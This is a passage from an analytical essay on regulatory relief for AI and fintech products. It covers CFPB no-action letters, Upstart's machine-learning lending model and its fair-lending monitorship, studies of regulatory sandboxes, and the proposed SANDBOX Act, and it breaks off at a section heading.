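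The CFPB ended the programmes in 2022 because it thought they had worked badly and favoured particular companies. In 2025 it withdrew later, stricter versions in a general clearance of guidance, before anyone could judge whether the new terms worked. This closed a way for companies to get relief from regulation, although the administration wanted lighter regulation.

The CFPB does not appear to have adopted a replacement. It could still write an individual letter, because in each version of the policy it reserved the right to give relief by other means. The statutory safe harbours also remain in force, so an authorised official could still approve a product. But a company that wants a letter or an approval now has no published procedure to follow.

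### The industry's case, and what a company can rely on

The industry argued that companies hold back useful products when the law is unclear. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2019), which represents consumer lenders, welcomed the three policies because they offered "a level of certainty" to established lenders as well as technology firms. The CFPB made the same argument in 2019. Many consumer finance laws are older than the products they now govern, and the agency expected reducing this uncertainty to bring new products, more competition and lower prices.

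Lenders also saw the letters as part of the CFPB's legal duties, since Congress had told it to promote innovation. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, pointed out in *Facts Matter* (2025) that directors appointed by both parties had supported the letters and that the agency had consulted the public on them before 2025. The group objected to several of the new terms, including one that excluded companies that were only under investigation. But it wanted the agency's next leaders to keep public comment on applications, which consumer groups had requested since the first consultation.

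The argument that comfort letters give companies certainty depends on the assurance lasting. In 2019 the CFPB tried to prevent sudden reversals by making the agency, rather than its staff, responsible for each letter. That protected companies from disagreements between officials, but not from a new director. The president can dismiss the director, so the agency's policies can change with each election.

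When the CFPB cancelled the policies in 2022, it stopped taking applications but did not announce that existing letters were void, so holders kept them. The cancellation also ended the procedure for modifying letters, which left companies without a standard way to ask for a modification when they wanted to change their products. This matters little for a product that seldom changes, but a company that keeps updating an AI model could soon have a letter describing a product it no longer sells.

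Instability also gives companies less reason to take care to keep a letter. In the earlier example, a 30 per cent chance of losing a letter worth $1 million made full care the cheapest choice for the AI adviser's developer, as long as customers could sue. But if the developer thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that a new director will cancel the letter however careful it has been, it goes back to basic care, because it will probably lose the letter anyway.

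The prospect of cancellation does not make a company as careful as it would be without a letter. Under the 2019 and 2025 policies, the CFPB promised not to pursue most past conduct after ending a letter, so a company could relax its precautions while the letter lasted and tighten them when it ended. Under the 2016 policy, staff could withdraw a letter more freely, but they still planned to act over past conduct only if the company had given wrong facts or broken the letter's conditions.

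An unstable programme probably also attracts a smaller share of developers that need several years to test a product, because they gain little from a letter they may be unable to renew or modify. A start-up that needs to reassure an investor or partner bank next month can still use a letter to do that before the policy changes.

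## What happened when an AI lender received a no-action letter?

Upstart, which received the CFPB's first no-action letter, runs an online platform through which banks make personal loans. Its model uses machine learning to estimate how likely each applicant is to default or repay early. In its application to renew the letter, Upstart (2020) wrote that the model used more than 800 variables, including education and employment history, and more than 9 million repayment events.

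A loan applicant fills in a form on a website, and Upstart checks whether they meet the minimum requirements of at least one partner bank. The model then estimates the risk, and a pricing engine turns the estimate into an annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of the loan including fees. The applicant gets no offer if that rate is above every eligible bank's maximum. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes these steps. It was written by Relman Colfax, the law firm that later monitored the company. All the banks share one model, so a bias in it would affect every bank's customers.

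### What the 2017 letter covered

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had since 1977 included an "effects test", which lawyers now call disparate impact. Under this test a lender can break the law without meaning to discriminate. A court asks whether a practice puts a protected group at a material disadvantage, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether another practice would meet that need with less disadvantage. If such a practice exists, the lender must use it.

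Nobody had settled how to apply this test to a model with hundreds of variables. Upstart told the CFPB that regulators expected lenders to run statistical tests but had declined to say which results would suggest a violation.

On 14 September 2017, staff of the CFPB (2017) wrote that they did not currently intend to recommend a case against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B over its model for unsecured loans. The letter ran for three years and covered the model as Upstart had described it. Staff wrote that they might revoke the letter for several reasons, including a change to any material feature of the product. They also wrote that it was not a safe harbour and that no court should defer to it, so rejected applicants kept their right to sue.

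In return, Upstart accepted a confidential compliance plan and reported to the CFPB every quarter. When the agency announced the letter, it said Upstart would share information on the applications it received, how it decided which to approve, and whether its model widened access to credit. According to LexBlog's *CFPB issues no-action letter to alternative credit lending platform* (2017), Upstart also committed to sharing the results of its tests for discrimination.

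### The 2019 results

The CFPB published some of Upstart's figures in 2019, in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. The model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average APRs 16 per cent lower. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 per cent in every racial, ethnic and sex group the company tested. Applicants with middling credit scores (620 to 660) were about twice as likely to get a loan.

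Upstart did these calculations itself, and the CFPB stated that it had not replicated them. Upstart also built the "traditional model", which used ordinary application and credit file data without machine learning. Its inputs included the applicant's income and debts, the size of the loan, and Upstart's approximation of the credit score variables in simple lending rules. Real lenders may have had better models, in which case the true gain was smaller. Upstart also imitated the models of three large banks and found that its own model approved significantly more people than they did at the same loss rate, but this was also Upstart's own analysis.

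This kind of comparison can show that every group gained without showing that the model treats the groups equally. Suppose the traditional model approves 50 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. If approvals rise by 29 per cent for white applicants and 23 per cent for Black applicants, the new rates are about 64 and 55 per cent. Both groups are better off, but the ratio has fallen to 0.86. The CFPB did not say which groups were at the top and bottom of the range.

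The agency also reported that Upstart's test for discrimination had found no disparities that called for further analysis under the plan. The test compared the disparities produced by Upstart's model with those of the traditional one, so it would not flag a disparity that both models took from the same credit scores. Upstart had also checked the traditional model for discrimination, but it ran that check itself too.

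### The renewal and the stock listing

The CFPB extended the first letter when it was about to expire in September 2020, and on 30 November it granted a new three-year letter under its firmer 2019 policy. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020) reports that the new letter's promise also covered the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

Upstart accepted heavier duties in exchange, although the 2019 policy no longer called for routine data sharing. It had to warn the agency before significantly changing the model, test regularly for disparities and for differences in accuracy between groups, and research less discriminatory alternatives. It also had to give the agency access to the code it used to carry out the plan.

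Sixteen days later, Upstart's shares began trading on Nasdaq at an initial market value of $1.88 billion. In 2021, its partner banks made 1.3 million loans totaling $11.8 billion, an average of about $9,100 each.

The CFPB said in 2017 and again in 2019 that it was not endorsing Upstart's methods. But Upstart introduced the 2019 figures in its publicity with the words "According to the CFPB". NAFCU, a trade association for credit unions, made the same mistake in *CFPB publishes update on credit access*, calling them the bureau's testing results. The CFPB complained of such misreadings in its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025), citing a 2021 paper by Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael as its example.

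The CFPB was partly responsible for this confusion, because it had published favourable figures that a company had supplied about itself on a government website. Rivals with similar models had no such figures to quote. An investor choosing between two comparable lenders could easily have believed that the government had tested one and found it fair.

### Two identical applicants from different universities

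The most damaging public evidence about the model came from outside the CFPB. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported what Upstart would charge hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would pay $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a similar New York University graduate, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*. The loan was for $30,000 (NCLC, *Examples of Discrimination*, 2025).

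Five Democratic senators then questioned Upstart and five other companies. They learned that Upstart sorted universities into eight groups by the average entrance test scores of their new students. The lowest group contained 999 institutions and the highest seven. An applicant's loan terms therefore depended partly on other people's test scores, and minority students more often attend universities with low averages. The senators urged the CFPB to end Upstart's letter and not to renew it.

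Upstart did not dispute the gap between the two graduates. It replied that its model did not discriminate and that it approved more minority borrowers than a traditional model. The senators objected that Upstart was comparing its model with a hypothetical one of its own, instead of comparing Black and Hispanic applicants with similar white applicants.

On 30 July 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, wrote to Upstart about possible discrimination. By 12 August the company was presenting changes to both groups. It stopped using test scores and grouped universities by their graduates' income instead. It adjusted the figures so that institutions where at least 80 per cent of students belonged to one minority group would count, on average, as equal to the rest.

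The CFPB renewed the letter despite the senators' advice. The next day, Upstart and the two organisations signed an agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), that appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor of the model.

### What the monitor found

Relman Colfax worked with a machine-learning company and a statistician. It estimated applicants' race, since lenders generally may not collect it, and calculated an adverse impact ratio, which is a group's approval rate divided by the approval rate for white applicants. If a lender approves 40 per cent of Black applicants and 50 per cent of white ones, the ratio is 0.80. The monitor looked further when the ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. For interest rates, it looked further if a group's average differed by more than 0.30 standard deviations.

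The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and again in the first quarter of 2022, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022). Women were also less likely than men to get a loan, but their ratio stayed above that threshold. None of the differences in interest rates was large enough to count. The monitor found no sign that any single variable was a proxy for race, but it could not rule out that the model combined several harmless variables into one.

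The monitor stressed that these disparities did not prove a violation. It had deliberately not adjusted for creditworthiness, and it often found similar gaps in other lenders' models. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows why a ratio cannot settle the matter. The researchers obtained all the risk variables used by an unnamed US lending platform and the repayment records of about 80,000 loans. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, because the model underestimated Black borrowers' risk and so priced their loans favourably. This does not establish that Upstart's prices did the same, and the profit comparison covers only people who received loans. Researchers and regulators have rarely had data good enough to repeat it elsewhere.

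Upstart called the approval gap an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, the company described its model as one of the fairest on the market.

### The dispute over a less discriminatory model

The monitor then searched for a version of the model that would narrow the gap without predicting noticeably worse. It tried different settings and combinations of variables, and found a version that would probably have been good enough. But Upstart updated the model before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended a procedure for testing every future version.

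Upstart adopted almost all of this procedure. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the company improved the tests it ran before each update, accepted the 0.90 threshold and tightened its limits on variables that might reveal an applicant's age. But it rejected the monitor's rule for deciding when an alternative predicts well enough.

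Suppose, hypothetically, that the current model scores 80 for accuracy, but its true performance could lie anywhere between 78 and 82. An alternative that narrows the racial gap scores 79. The monitor would accept the alternative because 79 falls within that range. Upstart would measure the difference between the two models directly. This difference can be estimated much more precisely than either score because both models judge the same applicants. If the alternative is reliably one point worse, Upstart would reject it.

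Upstart's method is better at detecting a small loss of accuracy, but it does not show whether the loss matters to the business. The monitor found that an alternative could be practically indistinguishable from the current model at predicting defaults, and that the loss of accuracy arose when the models also had to predict early repayment. It estimated that Upstart would probably gain directly from adopting the alternative, but that the effects on its banks and investors could hurt it later. Upstart replied that it depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy.

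Relman Colfax accepted that a court might agree with Upstart. But a developer trains its model to be as accurate as possible, so a fairer version will often be slightly less accurate. The monitor warned that if a lender rejects every less accurate alternative, even elaborate testing risks becoming "window-dressing".

Upstart offered other remedies. It had developed a new technique for reducing disparities, but planned to use it for racial gaps in approvals only if the ratio fell below 0.80, citing the technique's costs. It also proposed cheaper loans for disadvantaged applicants. The monitor did not verify the technique, and the two organisations declined to endorse the loan programme. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement.

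The CFPB's 2025 policy statement mentioned the disparities and the impasse. It left out the many recommendations that Upstart had adopted and the monitor's caution that the disparities did not prove a violation.

### Why Upstart gave up the letter

Upstart gave up its no-action letter so that it could add a significant number of new variables to its model. It told the CFPB of the plan on 13 April 2022. When the agency wanted more time, Upstart asked for the letter to expire on 30 May, eighteen months early. The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter and did so on 8 June, eight weeks after the first notice.

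Upstart had said it needed to respond to rapid changes in the credit market, according to RegReport's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022). *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request* (Manas, 2022) reports that Upstart also cited changing priorities at the bureau. The CFPB had called its no-action programme ineffective a month earlier, so Upstart had reason to doubt that the letter would be of much use for long.

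Even a friendly agency would have struggled to keep up with Upstart's model changes. The company released nine major versions in its first six years, or about one every eight months, along with many minor ones. At that rate, a three-year letter would have to cover four or five major versions. Upstart estimated that its model's accuracy advantage over a traditional model had grown by an average of 1.34 per cent a month, so waiting for a review meant delaying gains in accuracy.

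The CFPB also said in its termination order that, because the letter risked looking like an endorsement, any changes called for "more rigorous monitoring and assessment" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter*, 2022). As the letter became more valuable to Upstart, the CFPB needed longer to review each change to the model, and the letter slowed the company down more.

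A regulator could avoid this problem by approving a testing procedure, as the monitor tried to do, instead of a particular model. A company could then change its model as often as it liked, provided each version passed. But the two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as passing, which Upstart and its monitor failed to do in more than three years of work.

### Did the letter make Upstart less careful?

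There is no public evidence that Upstart took less care because of the letter. It tested its model more thoroughly at the end of the period than at the beginning. It also kept rejecting the monitor's accuracy rule for almost two years after giving up the letter, so protection from the CFPB cannot be the main reason it refused. The monitor reported disparities only for quarters when the letter was in force, so they cannot show whether the letter made Upstart less careful.

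The clearest improvement, a change in how Upstart's model used education data, came after pressure from senators and from two organisations that could support lawsuits. Upstart would have had much less reason to negotiate if it had held an approval with a safe harbour instead of a no-action letter. This supports the earlier argument that private claims can protect customers when a regulator has promised not to act.

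The letter had a mixed effect on scrutiny. It gave the CFPB information from Upstart that the agency would not routinely have received from a lender without one. Yet in June 2022, after almost five years of reports, the CFPB stated that it had not done the analysis needed to decide whether the model broke the Act. It may have written this partly to correct the impression that it had endorsed the model. If the statement is accurate, the agency had promised not to sue over a model whose legality it had never established, and had not used the data it collected to find out. The public did not see Upstart's reports either. Most of what outsiders know about the model's disparities comes from the monitor, whom Upstart voluntarily allowed to examine it.

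The letter probably added to Upstart's market value, but by an unknown amount. Upstart called it "very valuable" in dealing with legal uncertainty. The renewal came only sixteen days before the listing, which is too little time to prepare one, so Upstart must have planned the listing while the first letter was still in force. The company might have grown quickly anyway because its loans were cheap or its website convenient. By 2022 it valued the freedom to change its model more than the remaining eighteen months of protection.

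The CFPB's confidential files should show how the disparities changed from quarter to quarter, whether staff ever asked Upstart to alter its model, and whether the company found less discriminatory versions and rejected them. They probably could not show whether the letter caused any change, because that would require similar figures from before September 2017 and from rivals without letters, which the programme did not require to submit data. If the CFPB had asked a few rivals for the same data, it could have learned much more from its first letter.

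### What the 2026 rule leaves of the legal test

The legal test at the centre of the case has since lost most of its federal support. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removes the effects test from Regulation B and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The agency adopted the rule despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. It also restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Upstart had proposed this kind of programme to its monitor. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

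Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, including by using a variable that merely stands in for race. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and that law still applies to home loans, but not to most of the personal loans Upstart arranges. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* reports that some states, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, have strict rules of their own.

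Private plaintiffs can still argue that the Act covers disparate impact, whatever the regulation says. It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), and judges need not defer to that reading after *Loper Bright*. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit.

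Even if the challengers win, lenders may argue that the Act's safe harbour protects what they did in the meantime, because it covers good-faith compliance with an official rule as well as with an approval. Upstart had to report, test its model and open its code in return for a promise about disparate impact that bound only the CFPB. Under the 2026 rule, every lender gets at least that much protection without doing any of this.

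## What have studies of regulatory sandboxes measured?

Upstart's history shows what one company did with one letter, while sandboxes give researchers more to compare. By 2021, 57 countries had opened 73 sandboxes, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). Most studies measure whether companies in a sandbox raise more money, grow or survive. Evaluators of a legal services sandbox in Utah counted complaints of harm, but nobody appears to have measured whether companies take more or fewer precautions.

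### Funding and growth in the UK

In the early years of its sandbox, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) admitted companies in successive groups, so researchers can compare companies that entered at different times. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that companies raised 15 per cent more capital after entering and that their probability of raising any rose by 50 per cent. Companies that entered were also more likely to survive, and they patented more. The economists explain in VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* that they studied funding because start-ups with untested products and unclear legal obligations struggle to convince investors.

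These outcomes are weak evidence of how customers fared. A company may survive longer because its product is sound or because it escaped a fine. Extra capital gives a company more to lose in a lawsuit, which encourages care if customers can still sue. But investors who take entry into a sandbox as proof of safety may check the company less closely.

Hellmann and colleagues reached a different result on funding. They started from the 111 companies that entered between 2016 and 2019, kept the young ones with enough data, and paired each with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year. This gave them 46 pairs for company size and 38 for fundraising. The table shows their averages.

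| | Matched companies | Sandbox companies before entry | Sandbox companies after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees** | 10.6 | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| **Liabilities (£ million)** | 0.90 | 3.01 | 3.47 |
| **Assets (£ million)** | 4.35 | 2.25 | 3.65 |
| **Chance of raising capital in a given quarter** | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |

Sandbox companies had more employees than the companies they were matched with and raised capital more often, but both differences existed before they entered the sandbox. None of the changes after entry was statistically significant. Hellmann and colleagues concluded that the sandbox mainly selected stronger companies and did little to speed up their growth.

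They attribute part of the disagreement to Cornelli and colleagues' method, which lets the effect of entry vary with companies' characteristics. The small sample doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Hellmann and colleagues estimated that entry lowered the chance of raising capital in a quarter by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. A 50 per cent rise from 19.6 per cent would be almost 10 points, well outside that margin. Researchers disagree about one sandbox's effect on funding, even though companies and investors record funding carefully. They will find it much harder to agree on harm, which often goes unrecorded.

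Hellmann and colleagues also looked at start-ups outside the sandbox. When a company entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more raised money after a year. They tested nine dates for each outcome, so chance could account for some of this. Imitation is a plausible explanation. The FCA let an early crowdfunding platform use online quizzes to check that investors understood the risks, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. If so, a sandbox could increase risk among imitators that the regulator isn't supervising, and a study of participants alone would miss it.

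### How few companies enter US state sandboxes

Studies of US state sandboxes have mostly counted participants. The Pelican Institute's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2022) found that only five of 18 US programmes had ever had a participant. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2022) listed 11 states with sandboxes, but only Arizona, Hawaii and West Virginia had admitted a financial technology company. Wyoming's two programmes opened in January 2020 and had no participants almost two years later, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *State Lawmakers Need a Better Strategy*. Both think tanks favour sandboxes, so they had little reason to understate participation.

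Arizona opened the first state sandbox in 2018, and ten companies had taken part by June 2021. The official in charge told reporters that the companies "may or may not have gotten through their actual test", according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Relaxed Rules Attract Entrepreneurs to State Sandboxes* (2021). In the same article, Lee Reiners of Duke University called these programmes "signaling mechanisms" that let lawmakers look forward-thinking. Companies may see little value in relief from a state that can't bind federal agencies or other states. Programmes with so few participants can't show whether relief makes companies careless.

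### Utah's count of complaints

In 2020 the Utah Supreme Court opened a sandbox in which companies owned or staffed by non-lawyers may give legal help that the state's rules would otherwise forbid. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports 105 applications and 51 authorised companies by January 2024. Those companies had delivered 76,216 services and drawn 14 complaints. Nine of the complaints alleged a wrong legal result, a failure to use a legal right or the purchase of an unnecessary service, which are the harms the court tracks.

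There was one complaint of harm for every 8,468 services. Officials also audited three companies and found no substantial harm. The evaluators repeat the regulator's figure of one complaint of any kind per 4,011 services, but 14 complaints in 76,216 services works out to one per 5,444.

Complaints are a weak measure of legal harm because clients may not notice a mistake for years. Wills and other end-of-life planning made up the largest share of services for most of the sandbox's first two years, and mistakes in a will usually come to light only after the client has died. In response to criticism that waiting for complaints was too passive, the court told companies in March 2023 to survey their clients. The evaluators still had little data beyond the complaints and the three audits. Nobody collects equivalent data on ordinary lawyers, so it is unclear whether a rate of one in 8,468 is high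 or low.

Researchers at Stanford University have also studied Utah. LawNext's *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022) reports their early estimate of one complaint per 2,123 services. *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Ricca and Knowlton, 2025) describes consumer harm as minimal. It counts 20 complaints by April 2025 and estimates one case of harm per 5,869 services. The periods and definitions differ, so these rates don't show a trend.

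The people who assessed the sandbox had ties to it. The institute that employs Cornett and Bednarz published the model Utah based the programme on. Lucy Ricca co-wrote that model and was the first director of the office that runs the sandbox. She still sat on its executive committee when she co-wrote the earlier Stanford report, as Engstrom, Ricca and colleagues (2022) disclose in *Legal Innovation After Reform*. These ties don't make their counts wrong, and Cornett and colleagues criticise the office's data. But an evaluator without such ties might have looked harder for harm that didn't lead to complaints.

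Official records can miss many allegations of harm, as in Arizona. Since 2021 the state has licensed law firms with non-lawyer owners under a permanent reform, not a sandbox. The Stanford researchers found formal discipline against only two of these firms, for procedural and oversight failings. Journalists at *The Arizona Republic* then interviewed clients and read court records, and found more than a dozen firms accused of harming clients or breaking consumer law, according to LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026). The allegations included illegal automated calls and a deceptive scheme aimed at car accident victims.

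At least half of the firms worked in other states, where an injured client might not think of complaining to Arizona. Knowlton replied that she had seen no data showing that clients of these firms suffer harm more often than clients of other law firms. She is right that the investigation can't show how often clients are harmed, but neither can the disciplinary records, which omit most of what the journalists found.

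### A sandbox for medical AI

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock. *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, for which the agency chose seven products from 51 applications. The seven included software that summarises patients' hospital records and a tool that detects genetic eye disease. A research agency, Woodnewton, evaluated the programme through interviews, surveys and observation. It measured satisfaction, engagement and learning, and found that participants liked the programme but wanted it to produce clearer guidance.

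Woodnewton did not measure harm to patients, and the tests exposed patients to little risk. Even the "real-world" tests used past or synthetic data and kept the product out of decisions about care. Such tests are safe, but they can't show how a developer behaves when its mistakes could injure someone.

The MHRA's findings suggest that a short trial can also miss dangers that emerge later. When an AI system is consistently accurate, users may gradually check its output less, so human oversight that works during a test can weaken afterwards. Products based on language models may also start to perform functions outside their approved purpose if they lack active safeguards. Testing lasted about five months, but the programme's technical experts thought six to twelve would be more suitable.

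The UK's data protection regulator also runs a sandbox, but no published evaluation of it appears to count harm to the people whose data the participating organisations use. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* notes a "dearth of empirical research" on what sandboxes achieve.

### Why it is hard to establish cause

If sandbox companies had fewer accidents than their rivals, that might be because the regulator picked safer companies. The MHRA screened its applicants, interviewed the most promising ones and chose a varied group. Companies that expect to pass are also more likely to apply, although companies with dangerous products gain more from relief.

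Matching companies by age and industry removes only differences that researchers can see. As a check, Hellmann and colleagues compared companies already in the sandbox with others that entered later. This comparison deals better with selection, but companies probably apply when they are about to launch. Their incidents would then rise after entry simply because they had started serving customers.

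Sandbox companies also tell regulators more. Utah's general business sandbox, which is separate from its legal services sandbox, requires participants to report incidents of harm. The statute, published by FindLaw, lets officials remove a participant that doesn't. Companies outside the sandbox may have no such duty.

Suppose sandbox companies cause 10 incidents per 100,000 users and their rivals cause 20. If the regulator learns of 80 per cent of the incidents in the sandbox and 25 per cent of those outside it, it will record rates of 8 and 5 respectively, so the safer group will look more dangerous. The bias can also favour the sandbox if participants hide incidents to keep their places in it.

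### A study that could answer the question

A better study would compare applicants that the regulator only just accepted with those it only just refused. If officials score every application out of 100 and admit those with at least 70, companies scoring 69 and 71 should be much alike. A large difference in their later incident rates would probably come from the sandbox. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if officials record the scores before deciding and don't raise the scores of favoured companies to admit them.

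The refused companies must also launch their products, or they will have no incidents to compare. Many could launch without a no-action letter because the law is often unclear rather than prohibitive, but a company that needs a waiver usually can't launch without one. For waivers, the regulator could hold a lottery among acceptable applicants to decide which start first, and compare the early group with those still waiting. The waiting companies would have only their existing products to compare, so the comparison would show any change in general safety practices but not in the safety of the new product.

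Existing programmes may also have too few refusals to study. The December 2021 *Innovation Office Monthly Report* from Utah's Office of Legal Services Innovation listed 33 authorised companies and no applicant that the court had denied. Eight applications were on hold over referral fees, and nine applicants had withdrawn or stopped responding before officials made a recommendation.

Acceptance usually brings legal relief and closer supervision at the same time, and these may have opposite effects on care. To separate them, the regulator could assign borderline applicants at random to three groups:

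- supervision with relief;
- supervision without relief;
- neither, but with the same duty to report incidents.

Comparing supervised companies with and without the assurance would show its effect, and comparing the supervised companies that lack it with unsupervised companies that also lack it would show the effect of supervision. The regulator could require all applicants to agree to report for several years, so that refused companies couldn't drop out.

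Researchers should follow all three groups after relief ends. If the assurance had made companies careless, their incident rate should fall towards that of the supervised companies without relief, whereas the gap should remain if the companies that received relief were riskier to begin with. Most products improve with time, so a fall in incidents would prove little without the comparison group.

Serious harm is rare, so such a study would have to be large. At Utah's rate of one harm complaint per 8,468 services, researchers would need about 200,000 services in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Each group would be more than two and a half times the number of services the whole sandbox delivered in over three years. Researchers would need still more if a few careless companies caused most of the harm. Several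 regulators would probably have to pool their data and agree on what counts as an incident.

Precautions are easier to study because every company takes some. Researchers could record how many safety tests a developer runs before each release, how quickly it fixes known faults and how much it spends on monitoring. Kacperczyk and Schnabl's study of money market funds similarly measured risk taking directly, from each fund's holdings. Companies might run pointless tests to improve their figures, so an auditor would need to check the records.

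The regulator would have to publish every application, including those that companies withdrew, with its score, the decision and the dates when relief began and ended. It would also have to publish each product's monthly number of users, because incident counts mean little without it. It should define incidents, complaints and lawsuits the same way for every company and list the precautions alongside them. Companies that fear embarrassment could appear under code numbers, and approved researchers could see the full records.

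Utah's legal services office used to publish monthly reports that listed applicants by outcome and counted complaints, although only 13 companies reported data in December 2021. The office removed the archive of these reports from its website in early 2025. It also takes down the original authorisation papers of companies that leave the sandbox.

Utah's general sandbox requires a company to report, within 30 days of leaving, any harm to consumers, legal action and complaints that arose from its test. This report comes too soon to show how the company behaves once its relief has ended. To learn that, the regulator would need to ask for the same information again a year or two later.

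## What do current AI sandboxes and waivers promise?

Most sandboxes that researchers have studied cover financial or legal services. Since 2024, governments have been writing schemes specifically for AI. Most of these change a company's legal position directly, by waiving a rule or limiting fines, and few rely on a regulator's promise not to enforce the law. Utah, Texas and the European Union have passed laws of this kind, while the two US federal schemes are still bills and the UK's is a government plan.

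### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) on 10 September 2025. The bill, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), would have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) run a programme in which companies could obtain waivers of federal rules to test AI products or offer them to consumers. Congress has not passed the bill, and opponents were still campaigning against it in September 2026.

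The waivers could cover almost any federal regulation and its accompanying guidance, even a regulation that Congress had ordered an agency to write. They could not cover statutes or state laws, as Kraus explains in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (2026). Industry groups had already told OSTP which rules they disliked. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax lenders' duty to explain why they rejected an applicant, because some AI models are hard to explain. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted generative AI exempted from the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on banks' quantitative models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed to transport rules that assume a human driver.

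The transport rules support the argument that outdated law needlessly obstructs AI, since a rule about drivers may protect nobody in a driverless car. The lending rule, by contrast, lets rejected applicants find out what counted against them, and it exists to expose lenders that cannot tell them. Kraus adds that driverless cars arguably need new standards rather than none. The bill allows agencies to either modify or waive a rule, but does nothing to encourage modification.

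A company would apply to OSTP, naming each rule it wanted waived, the foreseeable risks and its plan for reducing them. OSTP would pass the application to the responsible agency within 14 days. The agency would then have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, OSTP would presume it had no objection. An agency that refused would have to explain what harm the waiver could cause, how likely that harm was and why it could not approve part of the request. The Abundance Institute, a think tank that backs the bill, praised it because it "flips the burden onto regulators", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*. That description is fair, because an understaffed agency could let a risky waiver through by failing to reply in time.

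A company that was refused a waiver could appeal to OSTP, which would have 60 days to decide. OSTP could also apply for waivers itself and, if an agency refused, rule on its own appeal. This part of the bill is the most open to favouritism, because a White House office could benefit one named company by overruling the agency that knows the risks. As some protection, OSTP would have to publish its criteria for assessing risks after public comment, and any company that met the conditions could use a waiver that OSTP had obtained on its own initiative. Meta welcomed the bill's broad scope, which it thought would help more than "a select few". But if a company requested the waiver itself, its rivals would have to file their own applications. The CFPB's complaint that a no-action letter gave Upstart an advantage over lenders with similar models could easily arise again.

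Agencies would weigh a project's benefits, which could include greater efficiency in the applicant's own business, against the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". A delivery robot that broke a consumer's window would qualify, but a model that overcharged borrowers might not. The bill doesn't list discrimination as a risk, so an agency reviewing a lender like Upstart would have to treat it as an unfair practice, which the lender would probably dispute.

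### Who could still act against a company with a waiver

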